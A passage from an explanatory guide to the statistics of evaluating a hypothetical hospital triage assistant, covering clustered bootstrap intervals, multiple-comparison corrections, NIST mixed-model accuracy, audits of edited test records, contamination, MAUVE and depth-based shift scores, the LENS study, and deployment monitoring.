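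Prompt wording and the choice of judge also add variation, and testing more patients doesn't remove it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured these sources separately in a safety test with 141 items. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design, with five prompts and eight repeats, reduced it by only another 5% at 120 times the original cost. A small pilot can show which source adds the most variation before the hospital pays for the full test.

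### Clusters of related cases and the bootstrap

A tester can easily turn 50 patients into 1,000 records by writing 20 versions of each, but these aren't 1,000 independent cases. If the assistant misunderstands a patient's condition, it will probably fail on many of that patient's versions. Records like these form a cluster. With *m* versions per patient and a correlation *r* between results for the same patient, clustering multiplies the variance by

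1 + (*m* − 1)*r*.

If *r* is 0.5, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 1,000 records give about as much information as 95 independent ones. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 6 points, while the ordinary formula gives less than 2. If all versions of a patient always gave the same result, the margin would be about 8 points, the same as for 50 independent cases.

Real tests have this problem too. For a reading test with thousands of questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled after accounting for questions that shared a passage. Hospital notes by the same doctor or from the same template may also form clusters. But Bowyer and colleagues found that even the adjusted formula gives intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few clusters.

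The bootstrap produces an interval by simulation when there is no convenient formula. The tester draws cases at random from the test set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. The tester repeats this several thousand times, calculates the result for each set, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the invented assistant with 20 wrongful discharges and 30 unneeded admissions in 1,000 cases, and a harm total of 1,030 units, this range is roughly 630 to 1,480. It is wide because most of the total comes from the 20 wrongful discharges.

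If the data contain clusters, the bootstrap must resample whole patients, with all their versions and runs. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases. The bootstrap can't make up for a small sample, though. If a test has no failures, no resample will have any either, so the bootstrap would put the failure rate at exactly zero.

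### Correcting for many comparisons

If the hospital checks each of its four claims in five patient groups, it makes 20 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. A tester who reports only the most striking of the 20 results will therefore often be reporting noise.

Suppose five comparisons give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.300. (A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.) Without correction, four are below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons and keeps only the first. Holm's method compares the smallest value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure, and keeps two. Both of these methods limit the chance of any false alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg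 method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, and here it keeps three.

The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made. The software library *evalci* (2026) enforces this by running all pairwise model comparisons and correcting across the full set. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrects its main tests together and labels the rest exploratory, which is sensible for a hospital that wants to look for unexpected problems without treating each one as established.

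Correction also makes real failures easier to miss, so the hospital shouldn't use it to dismiss a warning about a dangerous error. The hospital doesn't need correction if it approves the assistant only when *every* claim passes. If one claim is false, the hospital can wrongly approve the assistant only if that claim's test passes by mistake, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

### NIST AI 800-3 and mixed models

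Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings of an accuracy score in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which NIST published in February as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Assistant A's benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, since its answers never change, but its generalized accuracy is uncertain because another 100 patients might have easier or harder cases. The hospital needs to know the generalized accuracy because it will use the assistant on new patients.

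The report proposes estimating this with generalized linear mixed models, which treat each question's difficulty as a random draw from a population. In a simple version, the probability *P* of a correct answer follows

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a* + *d*,

where *a* is the model's ability and *d* is how easy the question is compared with the average. If *a* is 2.2, the model gets an average question right 90% of the time, but its chance on a hard question with *d* = −2 is only 55%. The software estimates the abilities and difficulties together from all the answers.

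Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the work, shows that the methods gave similar accuracy estimates on GPQA-Diamond but different intervals. For generalized accuracy, the simple average had the widest intervals, averages over repeated runs had narrower ones, and mixed-effects models had the narrowest. Some pairs of language models differed significantly on the fixed benchmark but not in generalized accuracy.

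Mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between runs. A group of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent from run to run but varied more between questions. The table results are therefore closer to assistant A's and the logic results to assistant B's, a difference that can't be seen from the averages alone.

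The narrower intervals depend on assumptions. The simple version above assumes that difficulties follow a normal distribution, that questions are independent, and that one difficulty value per question works for every model. Testers can check some of these assumptions against the data, but they can't tell from the scores alone whether the test questions represent the cases the assistant will meet. If all the test patients come from the hospital, even a perfectly calculated interval applies only to similar patients, not to those at the new clinic.

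A simpler interval is often enough. According to NIST's summary, the simple average gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, although they are wider than necessary. If the hospital tests one assistant once per patient with a yes-or-no result, and the patients are independent, it can use a Wilson interval. A mixed model is worth the extra work when the same patients appear in many runs, or when the hospital compares several language models and wants to know which patients are hard for all of them.

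## Building test sets that differ from the familiar data

To predict how the hypothetical assistant will do at the new clinic, the hospital needs test cases that differ from its own past cases. It can collect real records that differ, or edit the records it has. Real records show what happens in use, but they usually differ in several ways at once. Editing can isolate one change, but it can also change the correct answer without the tester noticing.

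| Source of shifted cases | What it can show | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later dates | Whether performance lasts as patients and practice change | Experts must write a new answer key |
| New sites or user groups | Whether the assistant works for the people it will serve | Access to records, plus a new answer key |
| Facts newer than the training data | Whether the model admits ignorance or uses new information it receives | The test expires when newer models learn the facts |
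| Changed wording | Whether phrasing alone changes the answer | Someone must check that the meaning is the same |
| Changed document format | Whether layout alone changes the answer | Software can do it cheaply, but may garble some records |
| Added noise | Whether typing errors or irrelevant text mislead the model | Cheap, but often unrealistic |

### Later dates, new sites and other user groups

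Testing on later records is the simplest option, because the hospital already has them. If the developer tuned the assistant on records up to December, the hospital can test it on those from January onwards. This also picks up gradual changes that nobody thought to simulate, including changes in how users phrase requests. But the old admission decisions can't always serve as the answer key. A change such as the home-monitoring service makes some of them out of date, so the panel has to judge every case by the current rules.

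The same applies to records from the clinic, where local rules may differ. To use invented figures, if two senior physicians each spend 15 minutes on a record, 300 clinic records take 150 hours of their time. Checking an edited copy of a record that already has an answer might take 3 minutes, or 15 hours for 300 copies. The hospital can therefore check many more edited cases, but only the clinic records contain the clinic's actual mix of patients, abbreviations and omissions.

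Language is one way user groups differ. Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, tested 13 models in 15 languages. They used the same number of questions for each language and based them on health information that already existed in professional translations, so the content was the same too. Models generally did worst in languages with little training text. In a test where models were told not to answer if unsure, a small model, Phi-4-mini, scored 91% in a group containing Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, but 24.5% in a group containing Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. A hospital that tested such a model only in English would miss this gap.

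### Facts newer than the training data

Ghosh and colleagues also tested models on drugs that couldn't have been in their training data. They used GPT-4 to insert the names of drugs approved in 2025 into passages of health information, then asked the models questions about those drugs and told them to decline if they didn't know the drug. Models declined between about 18% and 100% of the questions, depending on the model and the language group. Commercial models generally did best, and small and medically trained models did poorly.

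The test measures whether a model declines to answer when it lacks information about a new drug, but not whether it would handle that drug safely. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score, so a tester should also ask the same questions about familiar drugs, which the model should answer. For the invented assistant, a more useful test would put the new drug's prescribing information in the prompt and check whether the discharge plan follows it. These tests also go out of date, because a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on information about drugs approved in 2025, and declining to answer would then be a mistake.

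### One patient record and three edits

The table shows four versions of an invented record. The hospital's panel would admit this patient if he needs extra oxygen and send him home if he doesn't.

| Version | Text | Correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Man, 52, pneumonia. Blood pressure normal. Oxygen saturation 96% on 2 litres of oxygen a minute. | Admit |
| Clinic shorthand | 52M, pneumonia. BP normal. Sats 96 on 2L O2. | Admit |
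| Trimmed | Man, 52, pneumonia. Blood pressure normal. Oxygen saturation 96%. | Discharge |
| Deliberately changed | Man, 52, pneumonia. Blood pressure normal. Oxygen saturation 96% on room air. | Discharge |

The shorthand version keeps every fact that matters. A model asked to remove unnecessary words might produce the trimmed version, which leaves out the extra oxygen, so a doctor would assume the man's oxygen level is normal without it. If the answer key is still "admit", the test fails an assistant that correctly recommends discharge and passes one that overlooks the change. If 15 of 300 rewrites had a fault like this, a perfect assistant would appear to lose 5 points of accuracy.

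In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a patient's race and sex to 150 medical exam questions to see whether models changed their answers. For a 25-year-old woman with double vision, their software produced a case that began "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". The model's answer changed, but the case now described two people. Across the study, 20.3% of 5,400 answers changed. That figure includes answers to garbled cases like this one, and the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some answers would probably have changed even without an edit.

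A rewrite can damage legal texts just as easily. If it changes "the tenant must notify the landlord within 30 days" to "the landlord must be notified within 30 days", the clause no longer states who must give notice. An assistant that then answers "unclear" when asked who is responsible has read the clause correctly.

### Auditing the edits

Automatic edits need checking because many of them change the correct answer. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) examined five programs that edit a text until a model gets it wrong. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. For three of the programs, about 40% of the edits changed the correct answer, and for a fourth the share was higher. These figures are rough because GPT-4 supplied the new answers and was wrong an estimated 10–20% of the time. Even so, some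 of the errors counted against models may have been correct answers.

A common safeguard is to measure how similar the two texts are, but "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high similarity score. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) instead used entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another, and required each version to follow from the other. In the oxygen example, the trimmed record follows from the original, so a check in that direction alone could miss the fault. The original doesn't follow from the trimmed record, because nothing in the trimmed record mentions extra oxygen.

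In their audit, GPT-4o-mini wrote ten kinds of rewrite for each of 200 medical questions and was told not to change numbers, negations, timing, doses or severity. Of these 2,000 rewrites, 1,776 passed the entailment check, which required at least two of three models to give entailment a probability of 85% or more in both directions. Two judge models and a clinician then reviewed these separately. The judges rejected 23, and the clinician looked at those again and reinstated 8, leaving 1,761.

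The clinician rejected fewer than 1% of the rewrites that had passed the entailment check, which suggests that the check had removed most of the faulty ones. With only one clinician, the study can't show whether doctors would agree with each other. The clinician didn't review the 224 rewrites that failed the check. Some of them may have been valid but unusually worded, and losing those would make the test easier.

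The hospital could copy the human checks in *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first discarded edits that changed more characters than the task required. For four of the six tasks, people then checked that each remaining text contained the intended change and read naturally. For most types of edit, 70–90% of cases remained. Finally, people chose the correct answer for each edited text without seeing the original answer, and the researchers dropped cases where people couldn't decide. At the hospital, a doctor who saw only the trimmed oxygen record would write "discharge", and the mismatch with the answer key would expose the fault.

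If there are too many edits to check, the hospital can audit a random sample. If it finds no faults in 100 edits, up to about 3% of all the edits could still be faulty. It should audit each type of edit separately, because trimming a record is riskier than expanding an abbreviation.

### Results for changed wording

Alkaeed and colleagues ran their rewrites on 16 small open models. On average, 7% to 17% of the rewrites changed a model's answer. For 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewrite turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. They read off the answers without randomness and kept the answer options in the same order, so the changes came from the wording and not from variation between runs or order effects.

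The worst-case figure is useful because a patient's record arrives in only one wording, which could be the one the model gets wrong. However, the figure tends to rise as testers add more rewrites, so it is comparable only between models tested on the same rewrites.

Rephrasing the question and replacing clinical terms with everyday language did the most harm, while expanding or shortening abbreviations generally did less. Medical training didn't reliably help. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a current commercial model would change its answer. The researchers had also compressed the models to save memory. When they retested eight of them without compression, the share of questions with a worst-case change was usually lower. For Llama 3.1 8B on one of the two question sets, it fell from 20% to 12%. When the hospital names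 the model's version in its claims, it should therefore also specify any compression.

Typing errors are easier to generate than careful rewrites, but they seem to be a weaker test. Otmakhova and colleagues tested models on six language tasks and found that they had more trouble with natural changes to sentence structure or style than with random corruption such as swapped letters. Negation was especially difficult. The models included GPT-5, so this weakness isn't limited to small models. However, none of the tasks was medical or legal.

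### Results for changed formats and added noise

Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, tested whether models can work with the same vital signs in different record formats. Their test set, ClinicNumRobBench, uses measurements from 200 real patients. Each patient's data appear as a structured list, as sentences from one fixed template, and as passages that imitate real clinical notes. Software calculates the correct answers from the underlying numbers, so no physician has to write an answer key. The paper reports 1,624 questions, but its counts for the separate tasks add up to 1,424.

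Most of the 17 models could find a single value in any format. They had more trouble with questions that involve several readings, such as those asking when a patient's blood pressure first fell below a threshold or how many readings were abnormal. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy.

| Task | Structured list | Imitation notes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Find one value | 100% | 98.8% |
| Compare values over time | 86.7% | 72.2% |
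| Count matching records | 78.6% | 62.2% |

The imitation notes were about twice as long as the structured lists, so format may not explain the whole difference. Nguyen and colleagues also made smaller changes to the fixed template and found that abbreviations and missing units caused most of the errors, while punctuation hardly mattered. The clinic's "sats 89 RA" has both problems. Abbreviations did little harm in reworded exam questions, but they may matter more when they are the only clue to what a number means.

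Faulty test cases could account for some of the drop. The researchers checked 100 of the imitation notes by hand and found 96 correct, so the true share of faulty notes could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. If 4% of records are faulty, a question that covers ten records has a 34% chance of including at least one faulty record. Not every fault would change the answer, but an audit of questions that involve many records should check whole questions as well as single records.

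Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, used messier changes. Their 240 cases comprise 40 for each of six changes:

- irrelevant information that makes up 30–50% of the text
- everyday language in place of medical terms
- a patient whose account contradicts the test results
- emotional language
- events out of chronological order
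- a different sex, age or place of residence

On the clean versions, all seven models found at least 92% of the important facts. When the cases used everyday language, the four largest models each kept 37 of their 39 correct judgements about urgency, but a small model with extra medical training changed 10 of its 34. Contradictions affected even large models, with GPT-5 reversing 27% of its correct judgements and DeepSeek 6%.

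The contradiction test adds evidence to a case, so it doesn't test wording alone. In one case the patient denies drinking, but blood tests point to alcohol-related liver disease. The answer key gives the blood tests more weight than the denial. That is reasonable here, but it is a medical judgement, and all the cases came from clinicians at one institution. The percentages are also imprecise, because there are only 40 cases for each change.

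### Edits that should change the answer

A program that always recommends admission would pass every test of changed wording, because its answer never changes. So the suite also needs edits that change the correct answer, like the room-air version of the oxygen record. An invariance test checks that the answer stays the same after an edit, and a directional test checks that it changes in a known way.

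The best directional edits are small and have an answer that anyone can verify. Purkayastha and colleagues give an example in which a patient needs a first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The question supplies the volume to fill per kilogram of body weight and the target concentration, so for a patient who weighs 50 kg the dose is

60 mL/kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units/mL = 1,500 units.

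If the tester changes the weight to 100 kg, the correct dose doubles to 3,000 units. A model that still answers 1,500 has failed to use the new weight or has repeated a memorized answer to the original question.

Models aren't yet a dependable source of such edits. Purkayastha and colleagues asked six models to make the smallest realistic change that would make a different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded, and the best model succeeded 63% of the time. The most common failure was a plausible change that left the answer the same. An automatic judge decided what was plausible. Each model also had to answer its own edited question, so the low rate partly reflects wrong answers to good edits. It would still be unwise to use such edits before a doctor has checked them.

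Otmakhova and colleagues use a score that covers both kinds of test. Let *o*ᵢ be 1 if the model gets original case *i* right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and let *m*ᵢ be the same for the edited case. For *N* pairs of cases, the instability score is

*U* = (100 / *N*) · Σ |*m*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ|.

Suppose 100 patients all need admission. A program that always recommends admission gets *U* = 0 on shorthand versions of their records, which looks perfect. It gets *U* = 100 on versions that a doctor has edited to make discharge correct. But a model that is wrong about both versions of every record also gets *U* = 0, so testers need to report accuracy as well.

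Evaluators can also give credit only when a model gets every version of a case right. Gupta and colleagues found that Flan-T5-11B, an older model, did much worse by this standard than on the original cases alone. They also cite evidence that one expert can write about 1,000 such cases in a week, though medical cases would probably take longer.

Shen and colleagues argue that a model can look stable because it takes in too little information. A compressed version of the Qwen model reversed only 2.6% of its correct judgements when cases used everyday language, and 5.3% when they contained contradictions, which was better than most of the larger models. But they conclude that this stability was illusory, because when they added irrelevant information, the compressed model's score for extracting the important facts fell by 60%, while GPT-5's fell by only 2%.

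The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The researchers measured stability and extraction on different cases, and the compressed model judged urgency correctly in 39 of 40 clean cases. The extraction score also depends on the length of the answer, and the paper reports values higher than its formula can produce. Directional edits to the same cases would have been a more direct test. If the model had missed those changes as well, that would have shown it was ignoring part of the input.

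### Test leakage and LiveClin

Test leakage, also called contamination, occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. The model may then reproduce an answer it couldn't have worked out, which inflates its score. Public test sets are most at risk because developers train models on text from the web. A hospital's private records are safer, but they can leak if the hospital sends them to a supplier that trains on customers' data. A similar problem arises when a developer adjusts the assistant's instructions until it passes a particular set of cases, so the hospital should keep some cases that the developer never sees.

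*LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) limits leakage by using recent cases and replacing them regularly. Its first set has 6,605 questions about 1,407 patients from medical case reports published in the first half of 2025. One AI agent turns each report into a series of questions that follow the patient from arrival to later care, and another criticises the drafts. After an automatic check, physicians review the questions and reject any with a possible flaw. The work involved 239 physicians.

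The researchers plan to replace the whole set every January and July. They estimate that each update costs $53,500, mostly for the physicians' review, and takes about 11 days. They also keep a private set of questions that changes every month, to detect developers who tune their models to the public questions. In the first two monthly checks, scores changed little and the ranking of the models stayed about the same.

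In a pilot study, GPT-5 solved up to 45% of cases from before its training data ended, and nearly 10 percentage points fewer of those published afterwards. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop both to leakage and to newer cases that may depend on medical knowledge the model lacked, but the comparison can't separate the two causes.

The best model in the main test solved 35.7% of the cases, but a case counts as solved only if every answer is right. Cases average 4.7 questions, so a model with independent errors would reach this score by answering about 80% of individual questions correctly. Case reports also tend to describe unusual patients, so the result is a poor guide to performance on ordinary hospital admissions.

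Even a recent case is new only to models whose training data end before it was published. Models released in late 2026 may have been trained on the 2025 reports, so a tester has to compare each model's training cutoff with the publication date of each case.

### Shifted datasets that have become too easy

A shifted test set can also stop being useful because models improve. In a 2023 audit, Gupta and colleagues collected 101 pairings of training and test data from 177 research papers published between 2020 and 2022, and trained 19 models on them. In 14 of the pairings, at least one model scored above 90% on familiar data and lost no more than 3 points on the supposedly shifted data. Those pairings were no longer much use for measuring robustness, and often even a small model could handle the shift. Many of the others still caused large drops, including almost all of those on fact-checking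 or recognising paraphrases.

The models in that audit are now several generations old, so its list of easy and hard datasets is mainly of historical interest. Before using a public dataset, a tester should check whether current models still do worse on it than on familiar data. The hospital's own clinic cases don't need this check, because they represent the patients the hospital will treat. Even if the assistant does as well on them as on familiar data, the hospital has learned what it needed to know.

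## Measuring the size of a shift and the performance it costs

A tester who has records from the new clinic can measure how much they differ from the hospital's records and how much worse the assistant does on them. The difference can be calculated from the text alone, so it is easy enough to track every day. Measuring the loss in performance requires an answer key, but only that loss shows whether patients are at risk. The evidence for using the difference between the records as a substitute for the loss in performance is weak.

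### How MAUVE compares two collections of text

Hardly any two patient records are identical, so a tester can't simply count how many records two collections share. MAUVE, which Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in *MAUVE* (2021) to compare machine-written text with human writing, sorts similar texts into groups and compares the sizes of the groups:

1. A language model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts.
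2. A clustering program sorts the embeddings from both collections into the same *k* groups.
3. The tester counts the share of each collection in each group. Call these shares *P* for the hospital and *Q* for the clinic.
4. The program mixes the two in varying proportions, *R* = λ*P* + (1 − λ)*Q*, with λ between 0 and 1. It measures how far each collection is from the mixture with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(*P*|*R*) = Σ *P*(*j*) log(*P*(*j*)/*R*(*j*)), which is zero when the shares are the same.
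5. Each mixture gives a point with coordinates exp(−*c* · KL(*Q*|*R*)) and exp(−*c* · KL(*P*|*R*)), where *c* is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the curve through these points.

A score of 1 means the shares are identical, and a score near 0 means the collections hardly overlap. The mixtures are needed because the divergence between *P* and *Q* themselves is infinite if one collection has a group that the other lacks.

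In an invented case with only two groups, 80% of the hospital's notes are in full sentences and 20% in shorthand, and at the clinic the shares are reversed. An equal mixture of the two sites has 50% of each, and each site's divergence from it is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 ≈ 0.19. Over all the mixtures, the area under the curve is about 0.92 if *c* is 1 and about 0.36 if *c* is 5. The same notes give both scores, so a MAUVE score means little without its settings.

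*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore recommends using the scores only for comparisons. It also recommends at least 1,000 texts per collection, because small samples make the collections look more alike than they are. Each text should have at least 256 tokens, and many of the clinic's notes would be too short. A hospital can get a reference point by splitting its own records at random and calculating MAUVE between the two halves.

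*SOL* (Kornhardt, Piening et al., 2026), which proposes a rival measure, found that MAUVE could still change with sample size at 5,000 texts. When the embedding came from the model's internal state at the last token, MAUVE didn't detect that random words had replaced the original words at the start of a text. Averaging over all tokens fixed this, but the score was then already near zero with 10% junk tokens, so it couldn't distinguish moderate damage from severe.

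### What the depth-based delta score adds

MAUVE gives one number for a whole collection and doesn't show which records are unusual. Seegmiller and Preum (2023), in *Statistical Depth for Ranking and Characterizing Transformer-Based Text Embeddings*, start from single texts instead. The depth of a text *x* is

*D*(*x*, *P*) = 2 − the average distance between *x* and the texts in *P*,

where the distance depends on the angle between two embeddings. Typical texts have high depth and outliers have low depth. The delta score is the probability that a random new text *Y* is at least as typical of the familiar collection as a random familiar text *X*:

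Δ = Pr[*D*(*X*, *P*) ≤ *D*(*Y*, *P*)].

If nothing has shifted, Δ is 0.5. A Δ of 0.30 means the average clinic note is more typical of the hospital's notes than only 30% of the hospital's own notes are. In one comparison of human-written and synthetic texts, estimates from samples of 500 texts per collection were typically within about 0.01 of the true value.

The depths also let a doctor find and read the 20 least typical clinic notes, which may explain the shift faster than any score. However, depth reduces each text to one number. Clinic notes that differ from the hospital's notes but are equally far from the centre of the hospital's notes would get a delta score of 0.5, so Seegmiller and Preum recommend using depth alongside other measures.

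### Measuring the loss in performance

The absolute drop is accuracy on familiar data minus accuracy on shifted data, and the relative drop divides this difference by the accuracy on familiar data. Worst-group performance is the accuracy for the group with the lowest score. Suppose the panel of physicians writes an answer key for 300 clinic records, and the invented assistant gets these results:

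| Patients | Right on hospital records | Right on clinic records | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 65 | 588 of 600 (98.0%) | 132 of 200 (66.0%) | 32.0 points | 33% |
| 65 and over | 332 of 350 (94.9%) | 48 of 100 (48.0%) | 46.9 points | 49% |
| All | 920 of 950 (96.8%) | 180 of 300 (60.0%) | 36.8 points | 38% |

Worst-group performance at the clinic is 48%, slightly below the 50% that a coin toss would get on yes-or-no decisions. The relative drop of 38% also makes the overall result look better than it is. The assistant used to beat a coin toss by 46.8 points and has lost 36.8 of them, or 79% of its advantage.

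These measures don't show why accuracy fell. The clinic's patients may be harder to assess, or its notes may leave out facts that can't be inferred from the rest. To find out, a tester can train a second model in the same way on the clinic's records and compare it with the assistant on new clinic cases. If the second model also gets 60%, the drop probably isn't due to unfamiliar notes. If it gets 90%, most of the drop comes from the assistant's training data, and training on clinic records would help. The difference in accuracy between the two models is the loss against a model trained on the new data.

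### The LENS study

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured this kind of loss in a study called LENS. They used WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024 in exchange for free access. From the English conversations they kept the first prompt and response, about 479,000 pairs in all, and created 192 shift settings:

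- **Time (64 settings):** a model learns from earlier prompts and answers later ones. The data cover 12 periods of equal size.
- **User group (56 settings):** a model learns from one group and answers another. The eight groups differ in how early people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day.
- **Place (72 settings):** a model learns from prompts sent from one place and answers those from another. The nine places include California, Paris and Tokyo.

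The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each of 27 sets of prompts and responses, producing 81 models. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. In each setting, they compared a model trained on the familiar source with one trained on the same source as the test prompts, but not on the test prompts themselves. Both started from the same base model and were trained on the same number of examples. Both answered 100 prompts per setting, and GPT-4o, the judge model, picked the better response or declared a tie.

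The last column of the table shows how often each of two equally good models would lose if the same number of comparisons had a winner.

| Kind of shift | MAUVE | Delta | Lost | Won | Tied | Equal models would lose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 44% | 37% | 16% | 41% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 87% | 2% | 9% | 45% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 88% | 1% | 9% | 45% |

For random splits of the same prompts, MAUVE was 0.96 and delta was 0.50. The paper's main figures are an average loss rate of 73% overall and 88% across user groups, although its results table gives 87% for user groups.

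These loss rates count lost head-to-head comparisons, not falls in accuracy. If two assistants both correctly recommend admission but one always explains it better, the other has a loss rate of 100% despite being equally accurate. The loss rate also doesn't show how much worse the losing responses were. Two equal models would each lose 50% of comparisons if there were no ties, and fewer with ties, so the 44% for time is only slightly worse than equality, while the results for user groups and places are extremely lopsided.

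The 73% average hides that contrast, which comes partly from the design. For user groups and places, the comparison model trained only on data from the same source as the test prompts. For time, it trained on all periods up to and including the test period, so many of its examples came from the same periods as the other model's. Within the time settings, both the measured shift and the loss rate tended to grow as the training data got older. For example, a Qwen2.5-7B model trained on periods 0 to 3 lost 53% of comparisons on prompts from period 7 and won 30%.

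Repetitive prompts may have inflated the losses between user groups. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent variations of one template, and a comparison model trained on them would have an advantage that has little to do with general ability. The judge is another source of uncertainty, because it may not have followed its instructions to ignore the order and length of the responses.

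The results may not carry over to frontier systems. LENS started from base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It then trained them to follow instructions using 5,000 or 10,000 examples from one source. Developers of frontier models use far larger and more varied data, so a new user group is more likely to resemble something in training. Loss rates were no lower for the 14-billion model than for the 7-billion one, but this is weak evidence about models that are many times larger and trained differently. The study is more relevant to a hospital that fine-tunes a small model on its own records.

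A hospital that buys a general model may not know which data resemble its training data. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that all clinical datasets lie outside such a model's training distribution, so older ideas about drift in the patient population don't apply directly. The hospital can still measure shift against the records it used to test the assistant.

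### Harmless large shifts and serious small ones

In LENS, prompts shifted more over time than between user groups by both measures, but the loss rate over time was about half as high. The two-group example shows how this can happen. Suppose the assistant makes errors on 4% of notes, whether they are in full sentences or shorthand. Its error rate is then 4% at both sites, however different their notes are. Now suppose it makes errors on 3% of full-sentence notes and 40% of shorthand notes. The error rates are

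hospital: 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 40% = 10.4%

clinic: 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 40% = 32.6%.

The MAUVE score is the same in both cases because the calculation doesn't use the assistant's answers. A shift does harm when it makes the cases the assistant gets wrong more common, and comparing texts can't identify those cases.

A small change in the text can also be dangerous. If a laboratory starts reporting troponin, a marker of heart damage, in nanograms per millilitre instead of per litre, a worrying result of 60 is reported as 0.06. Only one line of the record changes, so the MAUVE score may hardly change, but an assistant that ignores the unit could send home a patient who is having a heart attack. Concept shift, such as the opening of the home-monitoring service, may not change the text at all.

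Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, found a similar mismatch in a model that classifies tumours from tissue images. Their detectors picked up changes in the inputs, but performance didn't always drop when the inputs changed. An indicator based on the model's confidence in its outputs tracked performance closely, and combining it with input-shift detection gave the most reliable results.

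Signals taken from a model can also become less accurate under a shift. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tests probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state and flag wrong medical answers. It measures how often a probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. This rate fell by about 0.03 for new medical specialties and 0.10 for new writing styles. Among the styles, clinical shorthand caused the largest drop. On questions from two other exam collections, the rate fell by 0.12 and 0.21. The models had only 2 to 8 billion parameters, but a hospital should still test any such error detector on a clinic's notes before relying on it there.

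### Monitoring when correct answers arrive late or never

After launch, the hospital often doesn't learn whether the assistant's advice was right. A patient wrongly sent home may come back within days, go to another hospital or recover anyway. If the hospital admits someone, nobody finds out how that person would have done at home.

Sometimes a later document can stand in for the correct answer. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes using final radiology reports this way to assess a commercial tool that flags bleeding in the brain on scans. Manual review would have taken too much time, so several language models extracted the diagnosis from the reports. An admission decision has no equivalent report. Even for scans, the method is weaker if radiologists see the tool's alert before they write their reports.

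There is no standard monitoring schedule to copy. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, list the detection of drift among the challenges and the best frequency of monitoring among the open questions. The hospital needs several checks because each of them misses some changes:

| Change | Input-shift alarm | Sampled expert review | Repeat of the original test |
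|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic's shorthand notes arrive | Detects it | Detects any rise in errors | Misses it |
| The home-monitoring service changes the correct answer | Misses it | Detects it if reviewers apply the new rule | Misses it until someone updates the answer key |
| The supplier updates the model | Misses it | Detects any rise in errors, but slowly | Detects changed answers at once |

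### Input-shift alarms

A simple alarm tracks one feature chosen in advance, such as the length of the notes, and misses changes in anything else. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the alarm program change the feature as records arrive. Before each new record, the program uses earlier ones to choose a feature *f* that seems to have become more common. It then compares the new record with a calibration set, a fixed sample from before any change:

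*r* = *f*(new record) − average of *f* over the calibration set

*M*(new) = (1 + *M*(old)) × (1 + *b* · *r*)

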